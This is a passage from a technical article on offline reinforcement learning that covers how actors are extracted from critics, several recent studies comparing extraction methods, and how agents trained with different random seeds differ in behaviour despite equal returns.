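Returns rose in many of the tasks tested, so the critic had useful information that the actor was not using. If returns fall instead, the critic probably misranks actions close to those the actor chooses, and the agent was doing better by not following that ranking. The step size $\beta$ has to be small, or the test will measure the critic's errors on actions unlike any in the data.

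### What later studies found

More recent studies agree that extraction matters but disagree on how to do it. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) studied robots that keep adding batches of their own experience to the dataset. Choosing among sampled actions clearly beat training the actor on the critic in this setting, whereas the 2024 results usually showed the opposite. The paper's explanation is that an actor trained on the critic adapts badly when new data shift the mix of actions.

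*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the actor without the critic. The actor only learns to imitate the data. At test time, it proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. Over 30 tasks, this raised the average success rate with an IQL critic from 47.9% to 68.5%.

In one control on a puzzle task, an ordinary actor trained with its critic succeeded 32% of the time. When the same actor proposed two actions and the critic chose between them, success rose to 64%. This control is especially useful for diagnosis because it shows that the critic's values were good enough to double the success rate, but the actor on its own didn't act on them.

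Sampling more candidates doesn't always help. In a task with two cubes, the imitation actor succeeded 69% of the time with two candidates, 77% with four and 62% with 32. The drop is probably because a larger sample contains more unusual actions whose values the critic overestimates. Picking one of the 32 candidates at random succeeded only 7% of the time, so the success depended on the critic's ranking. The method can't find a good action that the actor never proposes, and with another type of critic it brought no overall gain in two of the six environments.

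*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains the actor only by imitation, but then uses the gradient of the value function to steer each action as the actor generates it.

In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) keep the critic's learning rule but replace the single actor with a chain of actors. The first actor stays close to the data, each later one stays close to the one before it, and the agent acts with the last. They tested this on nine simulated robot tasks with TD3+BC, a version of TD3 with an imitation penalty. When the total push towards actions with high Q-values was moderately strong, the average score was 80 with four actors and 42 with one. With a weak push, which suited the single actor best, the average was 69 with four actors and 67 with one. The chain therefore mainly made the result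 less sensitive to the strength of the push.

Part of that gain may have come from changes in the critic's values, because the first actor also supplies the actions for the critic's targets. IQL's values don't depend on the actor, so the tests with IQL critics isolate the effect of extraction better. Results in those tests were mixed. Longer chains helped in one hopping task, but their performance collapsed in two tasks with expert data where a single actor did well.

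### Equal returns, different behaviour

One agent's Q-values may poorly predict another's behaviour, even when both agents were trained with the same algorithm, task and settings. Hussing and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 18 control tasks, changing only the random seed. Agents trained with the standard methods earned high returns, but their policies differed widely. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one agent began with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

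Small action gaps can produce such differences. Suppose one run values two actions at 6.1 and 5.9, and another values them at 5.9 and 6.1. Each action's value differs by only 0.2 between runs, but two greedy agents would always choose differently. Hussing and colleagues prove that if both policies choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, and $\alpha$ is at least the largest difference between their Q-values divided by $\kappa$, the KL divergence between the policies is at most $2\kappa$. In this example, $\kappa = 0.1$ requires $\alpha$ to be at least 2. At $\alpha = 2$, one agent takes the first action 52.5% of the time and the other takes it 47.5% of the time, so they behave almost identically, but only because both choose nearly at random.

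Their QED method applies this idea and lets the entropy fall as an agent's two critics come to agree. It reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100, and all the simulated cheetahs they filmed then started with the same wide jump. In the version that also trained its critics on transitions from a learned model, the uncertainty in the average return shrank by up to half. The policies still differed noticeably between runs in tasks with many joints, and the critics often took a long time to agree.

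Many tasks have several good solutions, so differences between training runs aren't necessarily faults. But because of these differences, a belief map, a measured choice gap or a list of risky states applies only to the agent it came from. If a developer retrains the agent, the tester has to repeat the checks, even if the average return is the same.
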